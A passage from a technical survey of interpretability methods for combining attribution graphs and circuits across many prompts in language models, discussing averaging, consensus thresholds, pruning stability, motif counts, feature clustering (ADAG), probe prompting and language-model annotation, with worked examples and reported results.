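| Prompts with both edges | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The mean is the same in all three columns. Counting how often each edge occurs distinguishes the half-strength case from the other two, but only the joint count in the last row distinguishes edges that are alternatives from edges that work together.

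The difference matters when predicting the effect of an intervention. Removing A lowers the input to C by an average of 0.5 in every column, but with alternative routes, C loses all its input on half of the prompts and none on the rest. A consensus threshold of 60% would return an empty circuit for these prompts, although each one has a clear path to C. A threshold of 50% would return both edges, which never occur together on any prompt.

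Joint counts quickly become unwieldy, because a thousand edges form 499,500 pairs and a mechanism may involve many more than two edges. One solution is to sort the prompts by mechanism first and combine graphs only within each group.

### Averages in task-level circuit discovery

The same problem affects older methods, such as ACDC and EAP-IG, which look for one circuit for a whole task. Their circuits usually consist of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, write the score that these methods compute or approximate for an edge *e* as

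$$a_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\Big(L\big(M(q \mid do(e \leftarrow e'))\big) - L\big(M(q)\big)\Big)$$

Here *D* is a set of prompts for the task, *M* is the model, and *L* measures performance, for example by how far the right answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) exceeds a wrong answer's. $do(e \leftarrow e')$ means replacing the signal along the edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name. ACDC runs the model with each replacement, while EAP-IG estimates the effects of all the replacements at once from gradients. Researchers then often keep a fixed number of edges with the largest scores.

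If a task has two routes, averaging gives each route's edges only half the score they have on the prompts that use them. Edges with a modest effect on every prompt can then outrank them. The score also measures each edge separately. Two edges that back each other up may both score near zero, because corrupting either one leaves the other intact.

Averaging does dilute noise. Gradient estimates sometimes give an irrelevant edge a high score on one prompt, but rarely on many. Wu and Barez compared circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John, known as the indirect object identification (IOI) task. On average, circuits from single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on those prompts. The circuit from averaged scores recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. All IOI sentences require the same skill, so this is a favorable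 case for averaging.

The year-completion task is a less favorable case. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely outputs in the graph for 1711, then measured them on about 100 versions of the prompt, one for each possible first year. The narrow feature active around 11 contributed to the output only for years ending in 06 to 14. A consensus threshold above 10% would remove it, and averaging over all the years would shrink its contribution to about a tenth or less.

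Other features in the same graph promoted large numbers regardless of the first year, so one could promote 62 even when the first year ended in 90. The multi-laboratory review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes this as a heuristic that beats chance but is often wrong. Such features would rank high in an average or a count, so the combined graph would give more weight to the part of the mechanism that does not depend on the first year than to the part that does.

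Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied the same task in 2023 and selected neurons by statistics aggregated over many prompts. They found neurons that suppress years below the input and promote years above it across the range of years. Goodfire started from a single prompt and found narrower features. The two studies also used different units, so the contrast may come from the dictionary as much as from the selection method.

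### Counting parts over different prompts

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies the consensus threshold on a large scale. For six tasks and five models, the researchers built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, consisting of the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect. They kept the parts that occur in at least a fraction *P* of these circuits. To see how much of each prompt's circuit the shared set $S_P$ covers, they computed

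$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt *i* and *n* is the number of prompts.

Measured reuse depends almost entirely on the size of the parts. At *P* = 50%, median reuse was 88.6% for whole attention heads and MLP blocks but 3.9% for individual neurons. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and blocks but 239,616 MLP neurons, so a circuit of large parts can stay the same while the neurons inside them change. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the shared parts were MLP blocks, which are probably necessary for nearly any task.

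In Gemma-2-2B, mean reuse was 17.3% for SAE features and 9.4% for neurons. Reuse reached 41% on addition but was between 2% and 5% on Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. With *P* raised to 75%, reuse did not exceed 8.4% on any task. Dictionaries four times as wide gave similar figures on the three tasks tested, so the extra feature splitting in wide dictionaries does not seem to explain the low reuse.

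Recurring features were not always the important ones either. On the IOI task, 256 features occurred in at least half of the circuits. When the researchers set all of them to zero, the model still answered every test prompt correctly. Removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, dividing its probability by more than 160,000. The comparison is uneven because a prompt's own circuit contains at least a thousand features, but the first result alone shows that the model could do without the shared set. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

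Counting finds whatever the prompts have in common, including their wording. Varying the template as well as the names can reduce this problem, because features that represent one template should then fall below the threshold.

A softer alternative to a threshold comes with *Circuit-Diff*, which scores features by how much their role changes after researchers edit a fact in the model. Its software adds up a feature's scores over all token positions and divides the total by the prompt's median, so that no phrasing dominates. It discards features whose activity rises on some phrasings and falls on others. It then combines the remaining scores $\Phi(p)$ over *m* phrasings with a power mean:

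$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The exponent ρ determines whether recurrence or strength counts for more. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary mean of 1. Setting ρ to ½ lowers the second feature's combined score to 0.25, and setting ρ to 2 raises it to 2, while the first feature's stays at 1. The researchers released this tool without evaluating it. The score can distinguish a feature that is always active at half strength from one that is active half the time, but like any score computed for one feature at a time, it cannot show whether two features are alternatives or work together.

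### Paraphrases of one question

Wu and Barez vary the prompt much less than the task-level methods do. They want to explain why a model gives a particular answer to a particular question, and they paraphrase that question to get a better circuit.

In one study, GPT-4o wrote nine paraphrases of each multiple-choice question, and the researchers used EAP-IG to score the model's edges on each of the ten wordings. They built a circuit of the same size from each set of scores, tested all ten circuits on the original question, and kept the best one. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, selects one circuit instead of merging them.

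They judge a circuit *C* for a question *q* by its normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

where *q′* is a corrupted version of the question that leaves out the information needed to answer it. If the full model favors the right answer by 4 logits on the original and by 0 on the corrupted version, a circuit that favors it by 2.4 has an NDF of 0.6. A circuit that favors it by 5.6 has the same score, because the measure penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting.

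On questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, best-of-N circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's 386,713. With scores from the original wording alone, the circuit needed about 200,000 edges to match that average.

Wu and Barez also averaged the scores over the ten wordings, but this worked no better than using the original alone. They suggest that the average may give too little weight to edges that matter only for the original wording. If so, the edges that matter can differ even between paraphrases of one question, and averaging can lose part of the mechanism.

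The best of ten attempts will usually beat a single attempt, partly by luck. To check how much luck can explain, Wu and Barez drew ten random circuits and kept the best. At small sizes, the best random circuits had an NDF near 0.2. Adding random noise to the original scores helped on a set of astronomy questions, but less than paraphrasing did. The paraphrases therefore contribute more than just extra attempts. But the NDF of 0.6 measures how well each circuit works on the question they selected it for, so it is not evidence that the circuit works on other questions.

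To look for a common core, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each for one IOI sentence in GPT-2 small. One circuit came from the original sentence, five from its "paraphrases", and one from scores averaged over 1,000 sentences. All seven shared 66 edges. Random sets of this size would share practically none, since the model has 32,491 edges. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one from the original sentence, so a strict intersection would drop them.

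The IOI "paraphrases" were other sentences from the dataset with different words filled in, so this compares different prompts. Wu and Barez regard it as preliminary support for a common mechanism. But the sentences are very similar in form, so some of the 66 edges may handle the template, as the shared features in Gemma did.

### Many prunings of one graph

A researcher can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the analysis. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) computes one raw attribution graph and prunes it with several combinations of thresholds. An edge's stability is the fraction of pruned graphs that keep it, which is $f(e)$ from above with pruning settings in place of prompts. Edges with a stability of 1 form the core circuit.

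In one run on a single prompt, Parekh used three settings:

| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Node threshold 0.6, edge threshold 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 |
| Node threshold 0.8, edge threshold 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Node threshold 0.9, edge threshold 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Union | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Intersection | 625 | 0.78 |

Influence retained is the share of the full graph's influence on the output that remains when only the listed edges are present. The core is about forty times smaller than the union and keeps most of this influence, but it has the same size and influence as the graph from the first setting. The node and edge thresholds change together, so each graph contains the one above it, and the intersection is the smallest graph. Agreement between these three settings therefore adds no information beyond what the strictest pruning gives.

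Agreement is more informative when the settings are not nested. Parekh also pruned the same graph with 25 settings, pairing five node thresholds with five edge thresholds. The core then had 180 edges and retained 0.72 of the influence. The 25 settings included the one that gave 625 edges, so most of those edges were missing under at least one other reasonable setting.

In the three-setting run, the discarded edges included 6,214 that survived only one or two prunings, and these carried 45% of the total influence of the edges present. Parekh therefore recommends reporting them separately as possible alternative pathways.

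Parekh also tested whether the core matters to the original model. On 20 prompts, Parekh zeroed the residual stream at a random half of all locations (combinations of layer and token position), then restored it at some of them. Restoring the locations of core nodes raised the logit of the right output by 19.4 on average, while restoring the same number of comparable locations elsewhere raised it by 1.6. When Parekh corrupted the model with activations from another prompt instead of zeros, the increases were 7.3 and 0.4, and the core did better on only 13 of the 20 prompts. Restoring a location restores the whole residual stream there, so the test is stronger evidence that these locations matter than that individual edges do.

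*CIRCUS* is also meant for comparing dictionaries, but its experiments vary only the thresholds, and Parekh leaves combining several transcoders to future work. All the pruned graphs for a prompt have the same active features and frozen attention patterns, so an edge can have a stability of 1 and be absent on the next prompt. The method is still useful before comparing prompts. If an edge survives many settings on one prompt and none on another, the difference is unlikely to come from the edge being just above the cutoff on one and just below it on the other.

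### Counting shapes instead of features

All these methods require matching the parts of one graph to the parts of another. Network motif analysis avoids this by counting small wiring patterns and ignoring what the nodes represent. Biologists developed it in the early 2000s to study gene regulation and other networks. Circuit-Motifs, a community tool by Michael J. Kenney listed on Neuronpedia, applies it to attribution graphs.

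A typical pattern is the feedforward loop, in which one node influences another both directly and through a third. The Dallas graph contains one because "Dallas" promotes "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". If the Oakland graph also has a direct path like this, counting feedforward loops would reveal the similarity even though the state features differ.

Arrows can connect three nodes in 16 different patterns, counting the one with no arrows at all. Large graphs contain many examples of most patterns by chance, so a raw count means little. Researchers compare it with a null model, which is a collection of random graphs that share some basic properties with the real one. A common way to make them is to pick two edges, a→b and c→d, and replace them with a→d and c→b. Repeating this many times scrambles the wiring while every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. The score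 for a pattern is

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the count in the random graphs. If a graph has 120 feedforward loops and the random graphs have 80 on average with a standard deviation of 10, then *z* = 4. The scores for all the patterns form a profile of the graph. Scores tend to grow with the size of a graph, so researchers rescale each profile to the same length before comparing graphs.

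A high score shows only that the pattern is more common than in the random graphs, so the choice of null model is critical. Influence in an attribution graph never flows backward, so only six of the 16 patterns can occur, and any three mutually connected nodes must form a feedforward loop. If the random graphs can have edges in any direction, such a triangle has eight possible arrangements, of which six are feedforward loops and two are cycles. Even a randomly wired feedforward graph would then appear to have too many feedforward loops and too few cycles. To avoid this, the shuffling should reject any swap that creates an edge from a later layer to an earlier one.

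Preserving the order of the layers does not remove every such effect. Features at the same token position can affect each other directly through the residual stream, while those at different positions depend on attention. Connections are therefore likely to cluster by position, creating triangles that a shuffle across positions would destroy. A chain of near-duplicate features in the dictionary, like the Copenhagen features in per-layer transcoders, could add many feedforward loops if its members also connect to one another directly. A profile shared by many prompts may therefore come from the architecture or the transcoder rather than from a computation that the model reuses.

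Graphs with the same shape can also reflect different mechanisms. In the example with A, B and C, every prompt has a single edge into C, so all 100 graphs have the same shape. Their motif counts would be identical, although the model uses A on half of the prompts and B on the other half. Simple counts also leave out the signs of edges, so a feedforward loop counts the same whether its shortcut promotes or suppresses the output.

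A graph's shape may still help distinguish kinds of processing. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that the attribution graphs of a model's written reasoning steps have different "structural fingerprints" when the reasoning is sound than when it is faulty. If this difference is reliable, it could help detect errors without matching features. Researchers would still have to examine what the features represent and intervene on them to find out which computation went wrong.

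## Grouping features by their behavior across many prompts

If a model uses a Texas feature on one prompt and a California feature on another, counting individual features will not show that the two play the same role. Grouping them into one supernode could show this, provided the group plays the same role on every prompt. A supernode that an analyst draws on one graph may not meet this condition. For example, the three "Digital" features in the acronym prompt belonged together only because their first letter mattered there.

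One prompt gives an analyst little information about each feature. Suppose one feature responds to cities in Texas and another to large cities in the South. An analyst who sees only the Dallas prompt might reasonably merge them, because both receive input from "Dallas" and both promote "Austin". On a prompt about Miami, only the second is active, so the merged group no longer represents Texas.

Two automatic methods group features by how they behave on many prompts. ADAG compares features by what activates them and which outputs they promote. Probe prompting measures each feature's activity on sentences written for the purpose. In a third approach, a language model groups each graph's features separately, leaving the group names as a possible link between graphs.

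### How ADAG compares two features

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process from tracing a circuit to labeling its parts. It uses MLP neurons, but the method also applies to transcoder features, so "feature" here means either one.

ADAG first builds an attribution graph for every prompt in a dataset. It keeps the features whose contribution to the five most likely outputs exceeds 0.5% of the sum of their logits. For each remaining feature, it then computes two lists of numbers, which together form the feature's attribution profile on that prompt:

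$$p_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad q_j = a \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is the feature's activation, $x_i$ is the embedding of the *i*-th token in the prompt, and $y_j$ is the logit of the *j*-th candidate output. The input attribution *p* measures how much each token contributed to the feature's activity. The output contribution *q* measures how much the feature raised or lowered each candidate's logit. The derivatives come from a linearized version of the model, so both lists include indirect effects through later layers and other token positions.

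Arora and colleagues tested how much an analyst misses by looking only at the tokens where a feature is most active and the outputs it promotes directly. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight tokens before a neuron's peak explained its activity well only in the first three layers. In more than half of the next-token predictions they examined, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position.

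To compare features *f* and *g* on a prompt *c*, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions, $u_c$, and of their output contributions, $v_c$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional and negative when they point in opposing directions. ADAG replaces negative values with zero, takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, and averages over prompts:

$$S_{fg} = \frac{1}{|C_{fg}|} \sum_{c \in C_{fg}} \frac{2\,u_c v_c}{u_c + v_c}$$

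The set $C_{fg}$ contains only the prompts whose graphs include both features. If there are none, the similarity is zero.

For example, suppose two features have input attributions (3, 4) and (4, 3) for the tokens "capital" and "Dallas". Their input cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If their output contributions to "Austin" and "Texas" are (5, 0) and (3, 4), their output similarity is 15/25 = 0.6, and the harmonic mean of the two similarities is 0.74. If the second feature instead suppressed both outputs, with contributions (−3, −4), the output similarity would be −0.6. ADAG would set it to zero, so the harmonic mean would also be zero. The ordinary mean of 0.96 and −0.6 would be positive (0.18), even though the features have opposing effects.

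Suppose the two features also occur together on a second prompt, where the harmonic mean is 0.44. Their overall similarity is then the average of 0.74 and 0.44, or 0.59. A third prompt whose graph contains only one of them would not change this value.

### From similarities to labeled clusters

ADAG next applies spectral clustering, which can group items that are connected through shared neighbors. Let *S* be the table of all similarities and *D* a diagonal matrix with each feature's total similarity to all the others. The method computes

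$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

and uses the *k* eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the features. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the features into *k* clusters by their coordinates. The researchers choose *k*.

To compare clustering methods, Arora and colleagues used prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. These are the results for 64 clusters:

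| Method | Variation in cluster size | Silhouette score | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean, normalized by *D*) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalized | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalized | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, not normalized | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the raw profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Both versions with an ordinary mean set negative similarities to zero. The variation in size is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean, so a high value means that a few clusters contain most of the features. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when features resemble their own cluster much more than the nearest other one. Opposing pairs are pairs of features in the same cluster that affect every candidate output in opposite directions.

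Most of the improvement over k-means comes from the normalization. With normalization, the harmonic and ordinary means give similar results. A silhouette score of 0.19 is low, which suggests the clusters have no sharp boundaries.

For each cluster, a language model then proposes several descriptions of the average input attribution and output contribution. A second model predicts these values from each description alone, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true values. On eight supernodes that researchers had drawn by hand for the Dallas circuit, an expert's descriptions of the inputs had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the best of 20 automatic ones. For the outputs, the expert's descriptions scored 0.65 and the automatic ones 0.81. The second model is tested on the same prompts that the first used to write the description, so a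 high score does not show that the description holds for new prompts.

### What the clusters did on different prompts

Arora and colleagues ran the full pipeline on the capitals prompts with 64 clusters and then zeroed the activations in one cluster at a time. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the cluster labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect on their own.

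The cluster labeled "capital city first token" is better evidence that several prompts share a component. Removing it made "Texas" the most likely answer to the Dallas question, at 93.4%. On a prompt about Los Angeles, the top answer changed from "Sacramento" to "California", at 87.1%. On a prompt about a city in Georgia, "Georgia" already seemed more likely than "Atlanta", and removing the cluster raised "Georgia" to 96.5%. The effect was similar on all three prompts, although they all follow one template.

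Removing the clusters for individual states had less consistent effects. Removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points below its level after most other removals. Removing "Georgia Savannah" reduced "Atlanta" from roughly a third to 5.5%. Judging by their labels, these clusters seem to be counterparts of "Dallas Texas", but the model depended on them to very different degrees. It may represent California through features in several clusters, so no single removal has much effect.

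Labels can also mislead. In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, removing a cluster labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1% on the Dallas prompt. Arora and colleagues describe this cluster as broadly representing capitals. The labeling prompt specifies distinctive labels of one to three words, which may favor a memorable example over an accurate general description.

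For addition, the researchers traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and formed 256 clusters. Some had a clear pattern: one tends to be active when the sum is near 40 or 140. But for 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single cluster changed the answer, and the probability of "42" never fell below 70%. Other clusters may compensate when one is changed, or 256 may be so many that each contains only a small part of a mechanism. The researchers also used ADAG to find clusters that make Llama more or less likely to give unsafe medical advice.

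### Features that never occur together

In ADAG, two features that serve the same function on different prompts, such as the Texas and California features, have a direct similarity of zero. Feature splitting and absorption create more such pairs, because both can leave features with related functions active on different prompts.

Spectral clustering can still group such features if they resemble the same third feature, but the outcome depends on the number of clusters, *k*. Suppose a Texas feature and a California feature each have a similarity of 0.5 to a general "capital" feature and zero to each other, and the dataset also contains an unrelated set of three features with the same pattern. With two clusters, each set of three stays together, but with four, each set splits and the Texas and California features are separated. The capitals results fit the four-cluster case, since many of the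 64 labels name a single state or city.

ADAG can also make the opposite error and give a high similarity to features that behave differently, because it ignores prompts where only one of the two is in the graph. A feature active on all capitals prompts could have a similarity near 1 to a feature active only on those about Texas, as long as the two behave alike on the Texas prompts. A similarity based on a single shared prompt also counts as much as one based on a hundred, even though it rests on as little evidence as a supernode drawn by hand.

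To address the first problem, a researcher could compare features by each token's role instead of the token itself. If "Dallas" and "Los Angeles" both count as "the city", and "Austin" and "Sacramento" both count as "the correct capital", a Texas feature's profile on one prompt is comparable with a California feature's profile on the other. This requires a template or a schema, so it has the same limitations as matching positions. Reporting how many prompts each similarity depends on could reduce the second problem.

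### Probe prompting

Probe prompting measures all features on the same set of new sentences, so the features don't need to occur together. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) introduced the method, and a 2026 revision with Gonçalo Paulo added large-scale interventions. Both versions use Gemma-2-2B and a public CLT.

The method starts from the graph for one seed prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is". A language model proposes relevant concepts and writes a probe prompt for each. The five probes for this seed include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and general descriptions of a state and a capital city. The software records the activation of every selected feature on every token of the probes.

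The results form a cross-prompt activation signature for each feature. It includes the token with the highest activation on each probe, how often this peak is on the same token, and how often it is on a function word such as "is" or "the". It also measures how concentrated the activity is:

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\text{peak} - \text{mean}}{\text{peak}}$$

A feature with an activation of 8 on one of eight tokens and zero on the rest has a mean of 1 and a sparsity of 0.875. A feature that is equally active on all eight tokens has a sparsity of zero.

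Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles. These are the main thresholds from the 2025 version:

- Dictionary features have their peak on the same token in at least 80% of the probes. A layer-0 feature that is active only on "iPhone" is an example.
- Concept features respond to several related words and are mostly in early layers. One responds to "Edward" and "Hopper" as well as to parts of "Nighthawks", the title of a Hopper painting.
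- Relationship features are active across much of the sentence, with a median sparsity below 0.45.
- "Say X" features are in layer 7 or later and have at least half of their peaks on function words. To find X, the software searches for a content word within seven tokens, usually looking forward.

Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. The Texas and California features can have the same role even if they are never active together, but they belong to different supernodes because their names differ.

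The role assignments depend little on the exact thresholds, which look arbitrary. Moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of at most 1.5% of about 8,000 features. There is less support for having four roles. When Birardi applied three clustering methods to the same measurements, they favored between 8 and 13 groups. The dictionary role in particular seems to combine two populations of features.

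### What transferred in the swap tests

To test whether the supernodes do what their names suggest, the researchers in the revised study swapped one entity for another. For example, on a prompt about Colorado Springs, they suppressed the Colorado supernodes and activated supernodes from a graph about Detroit, and the model named Lansing instead of Denver. They multiplied the suppressed features' contributions by −2 and the activated features' by 20. Birardi and Paulo report 45,596 such interventions in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, across four domains: U.S. capitals, book authors, company founders, and painters.

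Each domain has three kinds of supernode. For capitals, these are the city in the prompt, the state as an intermediate step, and the capital as the answer. The table shows how often the model produced the new answer after a swap.

| Domain | Pairs | All three kinds | Best fixed combination | Best for each pair | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. capitals | 2,450 | 31.5% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
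| Books | 90 | 5.6% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The fixed combination uses the same kinds of supernode for every swap in a domain. For capitals, the best fixed combination was state and capital. The next column shows the best of seven combinations for each pair, chosen after the results were known, with a search for a better intervention strength. The random sets have the same number of features in the same layers but come from outside the named supernodes. Their column shows the best result from three sets for each pair, with the same search over strengths.

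The fixed combination is the better guide to what would happen on a new pair, because a researcher could choose it in advance. The column of best results also had more attempts than the random one. The fixed combination still did much better than random features for capitals, books and products. The scoring was fairly lenient, because a short continuation only had to contain a significant word from the answer, but the same rule applied to the random sets.

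Including every relevant supernode in a swap often made it less successful. In the books domain, swapping the supernodes for the book and its author succeeded on 66.7% of pairs, but also swapping those for the character in the prompt reduced the success rate to 5.6%. According to Birardi, the character features represent the input, while the book and author features represent the output the model should produce. An accurately named supernode can therefore be a poor target for intervention.

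The failures show where the names are too broad or too narrow:

- A swap from Vermont to Kansas produced "Hutchinson" instead of "Topeka". The Kansas supernode seems to represent cities in Kansas more than the capital.
- A swap from Windows to Oculus promoted "Rift", the name of a product, when the right answer was the founder's first name, "Palmer".
- Some swaps were simply too strong. A swap from Ohio to Oklahoma began with a fragment of computer code at a strength of 20 and succeeded at 5.
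- Paintings mostly failed. The answers were first names such as "Claude", which have many other associations, and 17% of the nodes in these graphs were error nodes.
- On a French prompt about opposites, the rules gave incoherent groups because the software knew only English function words. Adding a French list fixed this case.

Birardi and Paulo conclude that the supernodes steer the model as predicted in all four domains. For paintings, this is true only in the weak sense that the supernodes did better than random features. No fixed combination succeeded on more than 6.7% of pairs.

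### Hand-drawn groups in the same test

The Dallas graph also has a public set of 22 features that a person sorted into five supernodes. Birardi tried to make the model answer "Austin" on the prompts for 49 other states. This worked for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and 38 with the hand-drawn ones. When Birardi shuffled the hand-drawn labels among the features, it worked for none. Supernodes from a single graph can therefore transfer quite well, at least to prompts with the same wording. The hand-drawn version amplified only 4 features per attempt on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic version. However, both versions relied on the automatic groups to suppress the original state.

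Choosing the most influential features without using labels worked poorly. The top 100 features in the Dallas graph succeeded for 6 of the 49 states, and the top 200 succeeded for one. In an earlier experiment, where the software could choose subsets of the top 200 by their supernode labels, the success rate was 82%, the same as for the full automatic method. Much of the benefit of the labels therefore seems to come from identifying which features to leave out, and some may come from having several subsets to try.

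### When one feature gets different names

The 2025 version of the study compared the Dallas graph with the Oakland graph and found that 25 of 39 features (64%) transferred, mostly in early layers. The revision shows that this pair is unusually favorable, at about the 93rd percentile among pairs of states, and that the average overlap is 10 to 15 percentage points lower than the Dallas and Oakland figures.

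Across all pairs of states, the Jaccard overlap between the feature sets was 0.54 in early layers and 0.29 in late ones. The overlap also declined for books and products. For paintings, it was slightly higher in the middle layers than in the early ones.

When two graphs share a feature, it can still belong to different supernodes:

| Supernodes in the two graphs | U.S. capitals | Books | Products | Paintings |
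|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 76.6% | 47.5% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Different but corresponding | 16.2% | 12.8% | 16.5% | 9.9% |
| Inconsistent | 7.3% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

Some of the inconsistency for books may come from the name-matching software, which has trouble with titles such as "Anna Karenina". The middle row points to a different problem. In the comparison of Dallas and Oakland, 15 shared features belonged to "Say (Austin)" in the first graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the second. A feature active in both cases probably promotes capitals in general, but the rules name it after a word in each graph's own probes. Researchers who searched other graphs for "Say (Austin)" would miss the feature even though it is there.

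Adding probes about several states to every set might give such features a more general name. It would also slow the method, and someone would have to decide how wide a range of probes to include.

### Linking graphs through a language model's labels

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* groups features without additional prompts about the topic. For each feature in a graph, GPT-5 mini writes a short description based on the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses and five texts that activate it. The model then forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges, renames or removes groups. Annotating a small graph costs about five cents.

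For 97 of 100 questions about state and country capitals, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. This result suggests that graphs could be linked simply by treating supernodes with the same label as the same node. A "Texas" supernode in one graph would match a "Texas" supernode in another, even if they contained different features.

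Matching labels across graphs would introduce several kinds of error. The researchers encountered two of them when they searched for the intermediate step by name. "University" wrongly matched "University of Budapest", and "Portuguese" failed to match "Portugal". They corrected these cases by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of graphs.

The labels also depend on the prompt. GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and the three most likely outputs, and is told to choose groups that help explain those outputs. On the Dallas prompt, it might keep Texas separate and merge the surrounding southern states. On a prompt about Atlanta, it would probably keep Georgia separate, and the Texas features could go in the southern states group. The Texas features would then have different labels on the two prompts, even if the model under study used them in the same way. Hiding the prompt from GPT-5 mini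 would make the labels more stable but less useful for explaining an individual answer.

A label can also be too general to identify a mechanism. When the researchers annotated about 200 sums, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to a step in arithmetic. Most had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Matching supernodes by these names would link almost all the sums without showing how the model adds. Yet the groups scored well on a standard interpretability test, in which another model has to pick the feature that belongs to a group from ten candidates. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The test measures whether the features in a group are similar, but similar features can have different functions.

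ADAG's clusters for addition were more informative, partly because the researchers could see how each cluster behaved across all 10,000 sums. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and different kinds of features.

Shared labels are most useful for finding candidate matches between graphs. If two graphs both contain a "Texas" supernode, a researcher can check how many features the supernodes share, whether their attribution profiles are similar, and whether one can replace the other in an intervention.

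### What researchers still choose by hand

All three methods save time. Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one or two hours, while probe prompting takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU. But each method depends on choices that affect which groups it can find.

| Method | Main choices |
|---|---|
| ADAG | The dataset of prompts, the cutoff for including a feature, and the number of clusters |
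| Probe prompting | The concepts and probes, the thresholds for each role, the list of function words, and the intervention strength |
| Language-model annotation | The instructions, the number of features to include, and how strictly to prune the graph |

Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand, using 20 for medical advice, 64 for capitals and 256 for addition. This choice affects the result. On the capitals prompts, reducing the number from 64 to 16 lowered the silhouette score from 0.19 to 0.07. Repeating the analysis with several values would show which groups persist, much as pruning one graph at several thresholds shows which edges persist.

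Probe prompting depends most on the choice of concepts. A language model proposes them and a person can edit the list, so the probes test ideas that someone already considers relevant. For example, if the model being studied finds capitals partly through a feature for southern cities, probes about individual states might give that feature a misleading name or leave it out of the groups.

For language-model annotation, GPT-5 mini is instructed to leave out features for grammar and sentence structure unless they are central to the prompt. This makes individual graphs easier to read, but it can remove the features that recur most. In Birardi's comparison of Dallas and Oakland, 119 features kept the same supernode in both graphs and carried about half of the total influence on the output. Across the study, such features usually represented function words and other parts of the question that stay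 the same from prompt to prompt.

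## Sorting prompts into families that use the same circuit

Averaging graphs over prompts that use different circuits can obscure those circuits, so some researchers sort the prompts first and look for a circuit within each group. Sorting is worthwhile only if a task can have more than one circuit, and in most circuit studies researchers have assumed that it has just one.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They first mixed addition with entity binding, two tasks that a model handles in different ways. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks what one box contains. For each dataset, they kept the 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the highest average scores and measured how well this circuit reproduced the model's preference for the right answer. A faithfulness of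 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model in which every component carries signals from a different prompt.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

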